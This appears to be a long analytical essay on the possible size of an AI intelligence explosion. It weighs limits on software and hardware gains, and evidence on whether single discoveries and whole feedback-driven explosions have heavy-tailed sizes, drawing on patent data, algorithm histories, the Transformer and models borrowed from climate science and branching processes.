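These hardware figures are better grounded than the software figure because they come from known physics. But they are upper limits, and engineers may not get close to them. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, that chips risk overheating, and that a new factory costs billions of dollars. These problems mainly affect the 2 OOMs left in the current type of chip.

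The larger ceilings also take longer to reach. Forethought considers it fairly plausible that a software explosion would slow after about 3 OOMs, and that chip technology and production would drive a further explosion later. In that case, the measured size of the explosion would be about 3 OOMs if measurement stopped when the pace first fell back, but might be more than 20 if it continued for decades.

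### Gains that need bigger computers

Some past software progress may have depended on rapid growth in computing power, and a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They removed innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same result. Even after adding published estimates for the innovations they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

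The missing gains seem to appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. At 2017 training budgets, they estimated its advantage at about 77-fold. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the innovations they considered, most of it dependent on scale.

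If that's right, a limit on hardware also limits software, because developers stop getting the gains that come with scale. They may also never discover methods that work only on computers larger than theirs.

Still, this doesn't show that the ceiling is low for a leading company, which would start its explosion on the world's largest computers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that, when progress depends on scale, the capability a developer can gain without raising its training budget may be much greater if that budget is large than if it is small. It leaves the size of that effect to future work.

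The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is also hard to reconcile with slow progress at a fixed scale. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of the gain came from the switch from LSTMs, and the performance target stayed the same throughout. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023 and ran no experiments on training data, so better data may explain part of the difference.

Forethought allows for fixed hardware by lowering r, the returns to research, from 3 to 1.7. It bases this reduction on two estimates of how quickly efficiency in image recognition doubled. OpenAI, which measured efficiency at a fixed level of capability, found a doubling every 16 months, while Epoch AI, which didn't fix the level, found one every 9 months. Forethought concedes that r could also fall much sooner than its model assumes if further gains require experiments too large for the available chips. That would be a ceiling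 in practice, and the table of seven factors doesn't help to locate it.

### Parts that cannot improve

Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one-tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to AI training. Suppose a model needs two algorithms whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, the overall efficiency A is given by:

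1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the costs start out equal and AI improves only A₂, overall efficiency can never more than double. Some algorithms also have low ceilings. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for instance, can improve by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress surges until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

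By this arithmetic, a gain of 6 OOMs is possible only if the parts that can't improve make up less than a millionth of the original cost. This is probably the best argument for a near ceiling, because one part that can't improve is enough to create one. But researchers can sometimes remove a slow step instead of speeding it up, as they did with the Transformer, which dropped the word-by-word processing that made LSTMs slow to train. The argument works only if AI software has a step that researchers can't remove or speed up, and neither Thorstad nor Cunningham and colleagues show that it has one.

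### Thorstad's other arguments

Thorstad argues against a strong claim, that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defends a philosophical version of this claim using the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show that small gains in ability would keep producing such large results through a long series of improvements.

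Most of Thorstad's other reasons concern the speed of growth and give little evidence about where it would end. One is that ideas get harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. But these diminishing returns didn't stop transistor counts from rising by a factor of millions over much the same period, because companies spent far more on research.

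Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, and few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent since 1972. As with chess ratings, how impressive these gains look depends on the scale used to measure them. But the argument is a fair warning against reading too much into 16 OOMs. On Forethought's conversion, they would bring the equivalent of 16 years of recent progress, and they would not make an AI 10¹⁶ times as clever.

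*Rebooting the singularity* responds to critics like Thorstad by separating a weak version of the singularity claim from a strong one. Davidson and a co-author argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. If so, a ceiling low enough to rule out the explosion Thorstad attacks could still allow a dangerous one.

### Tasks without checkable answers

A ceiling on effective compute differs from a ceiling on ability. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord worries that ability will level off on other problems.

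Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility with two kinds of capability. AI needs narrow capability to improve algorithms and broad capability to do most other valuable work. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so software progress can keep accelerating after broad capability has stalled. If the first tenfold gain in efficiency adds 5 points to a measure of broad capability, the next adds 2.5, the next 1.25, and so on, then broad capability never rises by more than 10 points in total, even if efficiency improves by 16 OOMs.

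They see no sign of this so far. Scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in training compute, over many orders of magnitude. But the index combines benchmark results, and benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score. In November, METR found that models did worse on work requiring judgement, which fits the more pessimistic view.

### A ceiling near human level?

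Uncheckable tasks are also the best reason to expect a ceiling near human level. When people write the examples and grade the answers, an AI can learn to match the best human work, but the graders can't reward an improvement they don't recognise. AI could still exceed this ceiling, because readers can recognise a better novel than they could write, and a business plan eventually succeeds or fails whatever the graders thought of it. Learning from business results could take years, though.

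For other tasks, there is little reason to expect a ceiling at human level. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal, run on about 20 watts and learn what it can in one lifetime. A data centre has different constraints, such as how fast chips can fetch data from memory, and it would be a coincidence if both sets of constraints led to the same level of ability. The ratings of chess programs, for example, kept rising at much the same pace after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

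An intelligence explosion could still end near human level because it starts there. AI has to be roughly as good as human researchers before it can replace them all, so an explosion that stalled after half an order of magnitude would leave systems only a little better than people.

Even then, there could be far more of them, working far faster. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a gain of 6 OOMs might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. In Forethought's example, a company goes from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts to 30 million, each better than a top expert by three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. If a ceiling kept every copy at the level of a top expert, the company would still have 4,000 times as much research labour as before.

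## Are the gains from single discoveries heavy-tailed?

If a few discoveries produced most of the progress in AI, another discovery of that size could cause a capability jump without any feedback loop. If the progress came from thousands of small improvements, a jump would require many of them to arrive at once. Researchers have measured the size of single advances in several fields, and most of the distributions they found are heavy-tailed. How heavy the tail is depends a great deal on whether they measured money, citations, computing steps or years of progress.

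### Jumps in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many more years it would have taken to reach the new level. Ten events clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead, and five more clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 events were at least 10 years ahead of the earlier trend, but those trends were so noisy, short or sparse that the jumps weren't remarkable.

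The large jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but contributed 14% of the progress in an average trend. That is a heavy-tailed pattern, though most of the progress came from the other data points. The true share of progress from large jumps is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends hoping to find jumps and offered rewards for suggestions. Grace treats 32%, the share of trends with a large jump, as an upper bound for technology in general.

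The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researchers extended. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the size of warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend.

Years of progress are also a poor unit for applying these results to AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that AI software improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a hundred years of progress would be 78 orders of magnitude, more than twice what Forethought allows for a civilisation that uses all of the Sun's energy. Explosives had improved only fourfold in the thousand years before the atomic bomb, so any large gain would have equalled thousands of years of progress. The table instead gives seven of the ten jumps as multiples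 of the previous record, with the time AI software would need to improve by the same factor.

| Jump | What improved | Gain | Equivalent time for AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 3-fold | 7 months |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 4-fold | 9 months |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height | 4.8-fold | 11 months |
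| Great Eastern, 1858 | Weight | 5-fold | 11 months |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 25-fold | 22 months |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivery | 35-fold | 2 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 2,250-fold | 4.3 years |

The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether a fivefold gain in weight is comparable to a fivefold gain in software efficiency. But it makes the historical record look less extreme, since six of these seven famous jumps would equal two years of AI progress or less.

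Some of the large jumps also came from smooth progress crossing a threshold. Four of the ten were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, including one in 1919. Aeroplanes were as fast as ocean liners by the time of the Wright brothers, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, the transatlantic record rose all at once to reflect years of gradual gains in speed. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes separately could have seen the jump coming.

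Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick check. If the pattern is real, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress, as happened with superconductors, where the record temperature climbed from about 30 to 125 kelvin in two years.

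### The value of inventions

Patents provide far larger samples than world records do. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, published in 2000 by the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff, compared eight sets of data on the returns to innovation, covering German and American patents, university inventions, new drugs and start-up companies. For the German data, patent owners were asked the lowest price they would have accepted for the patent if they had known in advance how profitable the invention would be. In each set, the top tenth of cases accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total value. Scherer and Harhoff concluded that even an investor with a large portfolio of projects would face considerable risk, because so much depends on a few successes.

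In *The Size Distribution of Innovations Revisited* (2007), Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen estimated the tail exponents using patent citations from Europe and the United States, valuations by patent owners in the Netherlands and Britain, and Harvard's licence income. Most of each distribution looked lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, but the far tails were heavier and looked more like power laws. The exponents were around 0.6 to 1 for financial returns and 3 to 5 for citations.

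Those two ranges imply very different tails. With an exponent of 0.8, a tenfold larger value is about one-sixth as likely, and the mean is infinite. With an exponent of 4, a tenfold larger value is one ten-thousandth as likely, and the largest value in a big sample hardly affects the total.

Gains in AI efficiency might not follow the distribution of either patent prices or patent citations. A patent's price reflects the size of the market as well as the technical improvement, so a 1% better phone battery can be worth more than a microscope that is twice as good. Citations measure how often later inventors had to refer to a patent, and they may do so whether it improved performance by 5% or fivefold. The patent data strongly support the claim that a few inventions matter far more than the rest, but they don't provide a tail exponent that one could simply plug into a model of AI progress.

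### Algorithms

Computer science allows a more direct measurement, because theorists can work out how many steps an algorithm needs. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced the history of 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. Each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem.

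By that standard, the average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, often over decades. About half the families improved little or not at all. For problems with a million inputs, 30% of families improved at least as fast as computer hardware, and for a billion inputs, 43% did. The median family improved by 6% a year for a thousand inputs, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion.

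A single family of algorithms shows most clearly why size matters so much. The maximum subarray problem is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. The programmer Jon Bentley describes how algorithms for it improved from needing about n³ steps for n numbers to needing about n. The last two improvements took one night and about a minute to devise.

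| Improvement | Gain for a thousand numbers | Gain for a million numbers |
|---|---|---|
| n³ steps to n² | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| n² steps to n log n | 100-fold | 50,000-fold |
| n log n steps to n | 10-fold | 20-fold |

The gaps between the same three discoveries widen as the list gets longer, so the distribution of gains has a heavier tail for large problems than for small ones.

Sherry and Thompson's sample probably overstates how much practical progress comes in large jumps. Their criterion leaves out constant-factor improvements, such as making an algorithm three times as fast at every problem size, and programmers make many of those. It also counts some algorithms that are faster only on problems too large for anyone to solve. Their results mostly concern differences between algorithm families, each of which may contain one or two improvements, so they are weaker evidence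 of how gains are distributed within a field.

### The pace of AI software progress

The sixfold figure for AI comes from placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first examines three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in the computing power used to train them, so comparing them shows how much capability rises with computing power alone. Any other gains in the best models over time must come from software.

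The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Software accounts for about 0.3 of those units. To gain 0.3 units from computing power alone, a developer would need about six times as much.

The estimate is very rough because it uses only three families of four models each. The first two Llama families imply gains of four- to fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, equivalent to 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

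Software's share may have risen since. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on that post, adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. It also reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but rising capability scores, as did GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan can see Anthropic's training budgets, which outsiders have to guess, so for Anthropic this is better evidence than any public estimate.

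We can't infer the size of individual discoveries from the overall pace of progress. A sixfold gain in a year could come from one sixfold discovery or from 180 compounding improvements of 1% each.

### One large discovery and many small ones

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by taking modern language models apart. Their total for 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, breaks down as follows:

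| Change | Gain | Share of the total in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to the early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data (the Chinchilla law) | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

One discovery contributed more than twice as many orders of magnitude as everything else combined. A few of the other changes brought gains of nearly twofold or more, but most brought less than 1.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been less smooth than exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

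The 352-fold figure is the weakest part of their case. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have. They measured how the gap between LSTMs and Transformers widened up to that size and assumed it kept widening at the same rate. Epoch AI calls this a heroic extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. The two largest changes still make up most of the total if the difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller than they measured, but nobody has trained a huge LSTM to check. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned Transformers.

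Independent estimates support a large gain, at least at 2017 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain and cite two earlier estimates, of 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. Even the lowest of these is much larger than the gain from any other single change in their list.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the best experiment on the years after the Transformer. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. They compared how much computing power each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Better data brought a 12-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. Together they brought a gain of about 15-fold, or 57% a year, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give.

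Both studies therefore find that changes to model design have been small since the Transformer. Better data could be one large discovery or a long series of small ones, and Patel and Han didn't break down the gain. The main steps they describe, such as collecting text from the whole web and training a classifier to pick out useful pages, look more like steady engineering. Progress was uneven, though, as a collection called the Pile did worse on their tests than the older one it followed. This may only be because the Pile's patents and legal opinions help little with easy multiple-choice questions.

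They also point out that measures of computing efficiency don't capture what may be the main value of model research. Many improvements prevent large training runs from breaking down, which makes more computing power usable. Such a fix might show no gain on a small model but be essential for one a thousand times larger.

Reasoning models are the most likely case of a large discovery since 2017. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or about 15 months of software progress at the current pace. The timing of the 2024 speedup only loosely matches their arrival. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speedup to April, several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The statistical method used to detect the speedup is also prone to false alarms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*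 tested a similar method on simulated data with no acceleration, and the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

If reasoning did cause the change, it sped up progress more than it immediately raised the level of capability. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the old trend would have only slightly underestimated the next year's models.

### When a discovery grows with the computer

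The Transformer's gain came gradually for a different reason. Like the fast subarray algorithms, it helps more on bigger problems, and companies kept increasing the size of their training runs. Much of its contribution therefore came in the years after its invention, without any further insight.

The measured pace of software progress depends on which older method new models are compared with. Suppose a company trains ever larger models with a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these models would improve exponentially, by 63% a year, compared with LSTMs of the same size, but would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

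Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that such gains would be harder to obtain with a fixed stock of chips. But he thinks AI companies probably compare their methods every few months. Computing power grows little in that time, so an old discovery that is becoming more valuable would add little to the measured gain. Davidson asks the companies to publish those comparisons, which could settle the question.

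### Steady growth from rare ideas or from many

Economists have also asked what the supply of ideas must look like for the whole economy to keep growing exponentially. Samuel Kortum gave an answer in 1997, in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. In his model, researchers draw ideas of varying productivity at random, and producers use the best one found so far.

Suppose the chance that an idea exceeds level x is x^(−a), a power law with tail exponent a. After N draws, the best idea is roughly at the level that only one in N ideas exceeds:

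N × x^(−a) = 1, so x = N^(1/a)

If the number of ideas doubles every two years and a is 1, the gain from the best idea also doubles every two years, so exponentially growing research produces exponential progress.

With a thin tail, exponential growth in the number of ideas doesn't produce exponential progress. If the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), the best of N ideas has a value of about the natural logarithm of N. Each doubling of the number of ideas adds the same 0.69 units, so progress is linear and its percentage rate falls towards zero. For a long time, this seemed to be a reason to think ideas must have heavy tails, because economies with growing research staffs have grown exponentially.

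Charles Jones, whose research equation appears in most models of an AI feedback loop, showed in 2023 that it isn't. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, an idea is a recipe that combines ingredients. With N ingredients there are 2^N possible recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out. The best recipe from a thin-tailed distribution is then at about:

ln(2^N) = 0.69 × N

In Jones's model, if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the productivity of the best recipe. The productivity of recipes has a thin-tailed distribution, but the number of possible recipes grows fast enough to make up for it. The model makes the strong assumption that researchers find the best recipe, even though a thousand ingredients allow about 10³⁰¹ of them.

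The two models can produce the same average growth from very different discoveries. The table compares them when performance doubles every two years. In the thin-tailed case, researchers start with a thousand ingredients.

| | Heavy-tailed ideas, a = 1 | Thin-tailed ideas in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between new records | About three years | About a day |
| Typical gain from a new record | An even chance of at least doubling | About 0.1% |
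| Chance that a record is a tenfold gain or more | One in ten | Practically zero |

A list of individual discoveries and the gain from each would show whether the gains are heavy-tailed, which the average growth rate alone can't. This makes studies like Gundlach and colleagues' valuable even with small samples. So far, the list for AI looks like a mixture of many gains below twofold and one that was far larger.

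Evidence that AI research has a high r (returns to research) is not evidence that its next discovery could be enormous. In Kortum's model, r is exactly 1/a, where a is the tail exponent, so an r above 1 would mean an exponent below 1 and an infinite mean. But in Jones's model, r can have the same value with thin-tailed ideas.

If the gains from ideas had power-law tails and researchers could search all the combinations of an exponentially growing list of ingredients, growth would be much faster than exponential. Steady exponential growth is therefore evidence that these two conditions don't both hold.

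### The dispute over lumps

People who worry about sudden AI progress have debated this question since at least 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a few deep insights to matter most, so a small project that found the last of them might leave everyone else far behind. Hanson saw intelligence as a large collection of tools and knowledge, built up by many people through many small improvements. He accepted that some innovations are much bigger than others, but saw no reason to think progress in AI would depend more on big innovations than progress in other fields.

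Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in structure, and only a few million years separate the two species. Yet this modest change to the design seems to have had an enormous effect, enabling humans to travel to the Moon.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution wasn't directed at producing animals that could build technology. When selection happened to favour the relevant abilities, large gains came easily because there had been no earlier selection pressure for them. AI companies pursue useful abilities directly, so they should make the easy gains as they go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the same reply, and adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than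 to language, which lets them share inventions.

Christiano also argues more generally that a very good system usually comes after a slightly worse one. If thousands of capable people are looking for something valuable, it would be odd if nobody found a mediocre version first. If so, jumps should be most common where few people are trying. Grace's data fit that fairly well. Including jumps from unclear trends, product features that weren't the main point of the activity, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. The Great Eastern was a commercial failure, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Earlier engineers may have had no reason to build such things.

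Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries. But physicists had discovered fission only a few years earlier, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, probably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Expecting a similar jump in AI requires some reason to think that a principle of that kind remains undiscovered. AI Impacts considers whether intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, and replies that people have discovered many simple things without causing a jump. That reply assumed that jumps were extremely rare. After finishing the historical study, Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

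In 2022, Yudkowsky and Christiano quantified part of their disagreement. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. That favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two. It also doesn't show that progress was lumpy, because many small improvements in quick succession would have led to the same result.

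AI progress so far has been closer to what Hanson and Christiano expected. In Grace's study, chess programs improved so smoothly that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts for dozens of other technologies also had few extreme errors, which would be unlikely if large jumps were frequent.

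The evidence on the sizes of individual discoveries favors Yudkowsky. In patents, algorithms and language models, a few advances outweigh most of the others. But such large discoveries do not necessarily produce sudden jumps in capability. The Transformer is the largest discovery in the AI record, and the trend since then has been smooth enough that people argue over whether it is exponential.

Gundlach and colleagues' data contain one discovery of that size in eleven years. A sensible guess is that human researchers make about one a decade, but with only one case to go on, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Automated researchers might find the next one much sooner.

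Another discovery as large as the Transformer could also arrive more abruptly. The largest training runs in 2017 were small by today's standards, so much of the Transformer's advantage appeared only when bigger computers became available. Companies now have those computers. If they found a method with a 352-fold advantage at the scale they already use, they would gain 2.5 OOMs, or more than three years of software progress, as soon as they had trained a model with it. This is less likely because researchers usually test ideas on small models first, where such a discovery may look no better than the hundreds of others that bring gains of a few per cent.

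## Why might the sizes of whole explosions be heavy-tailed?

The size of an intelligence explosion could have a heavy tail even if every discovery in it were small. Each improvement helps produce later ones, so a slight difference in the strength of that feedback can compound into a very large difference in the explosion's total size. Researchers studying earthquakes, nuclear reactions and the climate have worked out the mathematics of such feedback, and much of it applies to AI.

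### Returns just below the threshold

Suppose AI takes over all of a company's research, and software progress immediately becomes f times as fast. If r, the returns to research, is a constant below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. Progress eventually slows to its old pace, and the size of the explosion is the total gain up to that point.

In Forethought's model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p, as before, measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research. After n doublings, the pace is f × 2^(−np(1/r − 1)) times what it was before the handover. The explosion ends when this equals 1, which gives a total gain, 2^n, of:

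gain = f^(1/[p(1/r − 1)])

This formula is derived from the model's rule but is not one of Forethought's results, and it leaves out the model's ceiling. The table uses Forethought's median values, f = 8 and p = 0.3, and its assumption that software had been doubling every three months.

| r | Extra time for each doubling | Total gain | Time until the old pace returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% | 2 OOMs | 7 months |
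| 0.6 | 15% | 4.5 OOMs | 18 months |
| 0.8 | 5% | 12 OOMs | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 2% | 27 OOMs | 9 years |
| 0.95 | 1% | 57 OOMs | 20 years |
| 1 or more | None | Unlimited | Never |

Raising r from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 2.5 OOMs, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 15. (These are OOMs of software as Forethought measures it, by how many extra AI researchers an improvement is worth. A doubling of training efficiency counts as about two doublings, so 12 OOMs here are about 6 OOMs of training efficiency.)

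Anyone who thinks r could be anywhere around 1 therefore has to give some probability to very large gains. When r is below 1, the gain exceeds x OOMs only if r is between x/(x + 3) and 1. For large x, that interval is about 3/x wide, so the probability of exceeding x OOMs falls only about as fast as 1/x.

Forethought spreads its probability for r evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a 42% chance that r is below 1. In those cases, the chance of a gain above 10 OOMs is 29%, above 20 OOMs 15%, above 40 OOMs 8%, and above 100 OOMs 3%. This distribution is close to a power law with a tail exponent of 1, so the average number of OOMs is infinite. In the other 58% of cases, growth never slows unless it reaches a ceiling.

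The largest gains in the table also arrive very slowly. When r is below 1, software progress is never more than eight times as fast as before, and it averages about two and a half times as fast over the whole explosion. A single year can bring at most eight years of progress at the old pace, or about 10 OOMs, so the gain over a fixed year doesn't have a heavy tail, even though the total gain does.

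The tail also depends on r being plausibly close to 1. Someone who was sure that r was at most 0.7 could rule out gains above 7 OOMs, but current estimates don't justify that confidence. Forethought started from a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition, raised it to about 4 to account for smarter models and later stages of training, then cut it to 1.2 because hardware would be fixed and easy improvements would run out. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the returns to all research inputs combined are about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

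### The same arithmetic in climate science

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, asked why thirty years of research had barely narrowed estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Without feedback, the warming would be about 1.2°C. But warming changes clouds, water vapour and ice in ways that cause more warming. If F is the share of the total warming that comes from feedback, then:

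warming = 1.2°C / (1 − F)

With F at 0.65, a typical value in climate models, the planet warms by 3.4°C. The models' values of F typically differ from this by about 0.13 in either direction. An F of 0.52 gives 2.5°C of warming, and an F of 0.78 gives 5.5°C. A symmetrical bell curve for F therefore produces a distribution for warming with a long upper tail. Far out, that tail falls like 1/x, for the same reason as in the AI calculation.

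*Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable* (Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau, 2009) objects that reducing the uncertainty about feedback reduces the uncertainty about warming almost in proportion, and that a bell curve for F allows it to reach 1, which would mean runaway warming. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) replies that the lopsidedness of the warming distribution is very hard to remove. In its version of the model, warming has a median of 3.4°C, a 5% chance of being below 2.1°C and a 5% chance of being above 8.6°C, so the range above the median is four times as wide as the range below it. Halving the uncertainty about F still leaves the upper range twice as wide as the lower one.

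The objection about runaway warming matters less for the climate than it would for AI. In the climate model, the chance that F reaches 1 is about 0.4%, and nobody thinks that case describes the real Earth. In AI research, r above 1 is a serious possibility, and Forethought estimates that it is more likely than not. The timing is similar, though, in that Roe and Armour note that very high warming would take the longest to arrive, and the largest AI gains also take the longest when r is slightly below 1.

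A similar formula describes AI research while people still do part of it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. After Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit.

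Dividing 9 by 15 gives a feedback factor of 0.6. If the factor stayed at that level, AI's help would eventually make software progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At 0.8 progress would be 5 times as fast, and at 0.9 it would be 10 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, so small errors in measuring it will matter more.

### Chains of improvements

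A branching process tracks individual improvements instead of a smooth level of software. Each improvement leads to μ others on average, each of those leads to μ more, and so on. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) recounts how Francis Galton posed the problem in the nineteenth century to study why prominent families die out. Scientists at Los Alamos later used the same mathematics for neutrons, and a seismologist used it for earthquakes, in which one slipping patch of a fault can set off its neighbours.

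Starting from one improvement, the expected total is 1 + μ + μ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − μ) when μ is below 1. That is 2 improvements if μ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. When μ is exactly 1, every chain still ends, but the expected total is infinite. The chance that the total reaches at least n is then about:

√(2/(πn))

This gives an 8% chance of reaching 100 improvements and a 0.8% chance of reaching 10,000. If each improvement raises efficiency by 1%, 100 of them multiply it by 2.7, and 10,000 raise it by 43 OOMs. The formula assumes the number of successors has a variance of 1. In Corral and Font-Clos's main example, each event has two chances to trigger another, so the variance is 0.5 and the chance of reaching 100 rises to 11%.

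When μ is below 1, the power law holds only up to a total of roughly 1/(1 − μ)², which is 100 when μ is 0.9. Larger totals become exponentially rarer. When μ is above 1, some chains never end, but with two chances per event and a μ of 1.1, about two-thirds still die out.

A heavy tail therefore requires μ to be very close to 1. Earthquakes seem to be that close. For every hundred earthquakes of at least magnitude 3, there are about ten of at least magnitude 4 and one of at least magnitude 5, and each step up in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. The energy released therefore follows a power law with a tail exponent of about 2/3, fairly close to the model's 1/2. Physicists have proposed that some feedback keeps such systems at the threshold. AI research has no known equivalent, unless people deliberately hold progress there.

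The bigger difficulty is that AI research wouldn't start from a single improvement. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the question of self-improving AI with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 others on average, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A reactor contains so many neutrons that luck averages out. If each neutron led to only 0.9 others on average, the reaction would die away every time.

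The same averaging applies to a company that starts with a thousand separate improvements. If μ is 0.9, it will end up with about 10,000 improvements, give or take 10%. Luck would matter much only if μ were within about a thousandth of 1. Branching explains a heavy tail well only if the explosion depends on a few rare breakthroughs, each of which might or might not lead to another.

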